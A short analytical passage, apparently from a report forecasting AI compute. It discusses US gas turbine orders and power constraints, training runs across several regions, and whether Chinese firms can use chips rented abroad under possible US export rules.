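Other developments would justify giving power construction less weight. Orders for gas turbines reached 51 GW in 2025 and 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global, after years of never exceeding 11 GW. The highest annual total in recent decades was 66 GW, in 2000. If manufacturers deliver these turbines on time, many of the plants will open between 2028 and 2031, and the American power shortage in those years could mostly disappear. If deliveries are late by a year or more, the factor for 2031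 should rise.

A large training run across several American regions would also reduce the importance of power at any one site.

A change in the rules on renting chips abroad could shift the Chinese forecast faster than new power plants could. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e abroad. That is more than a third of all the computing available to them, and much of it is newer than the chips at home. Distance from China hardly matters when a whole training run takes place at one foreign site, although ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that these chips could support large runs. If the United States cut off this supply, for example by passing and enforcing the proposed Remote Access Security Act, Chinese developers would have to rely on sites at home, where they have too few chips despite having plenty of power.
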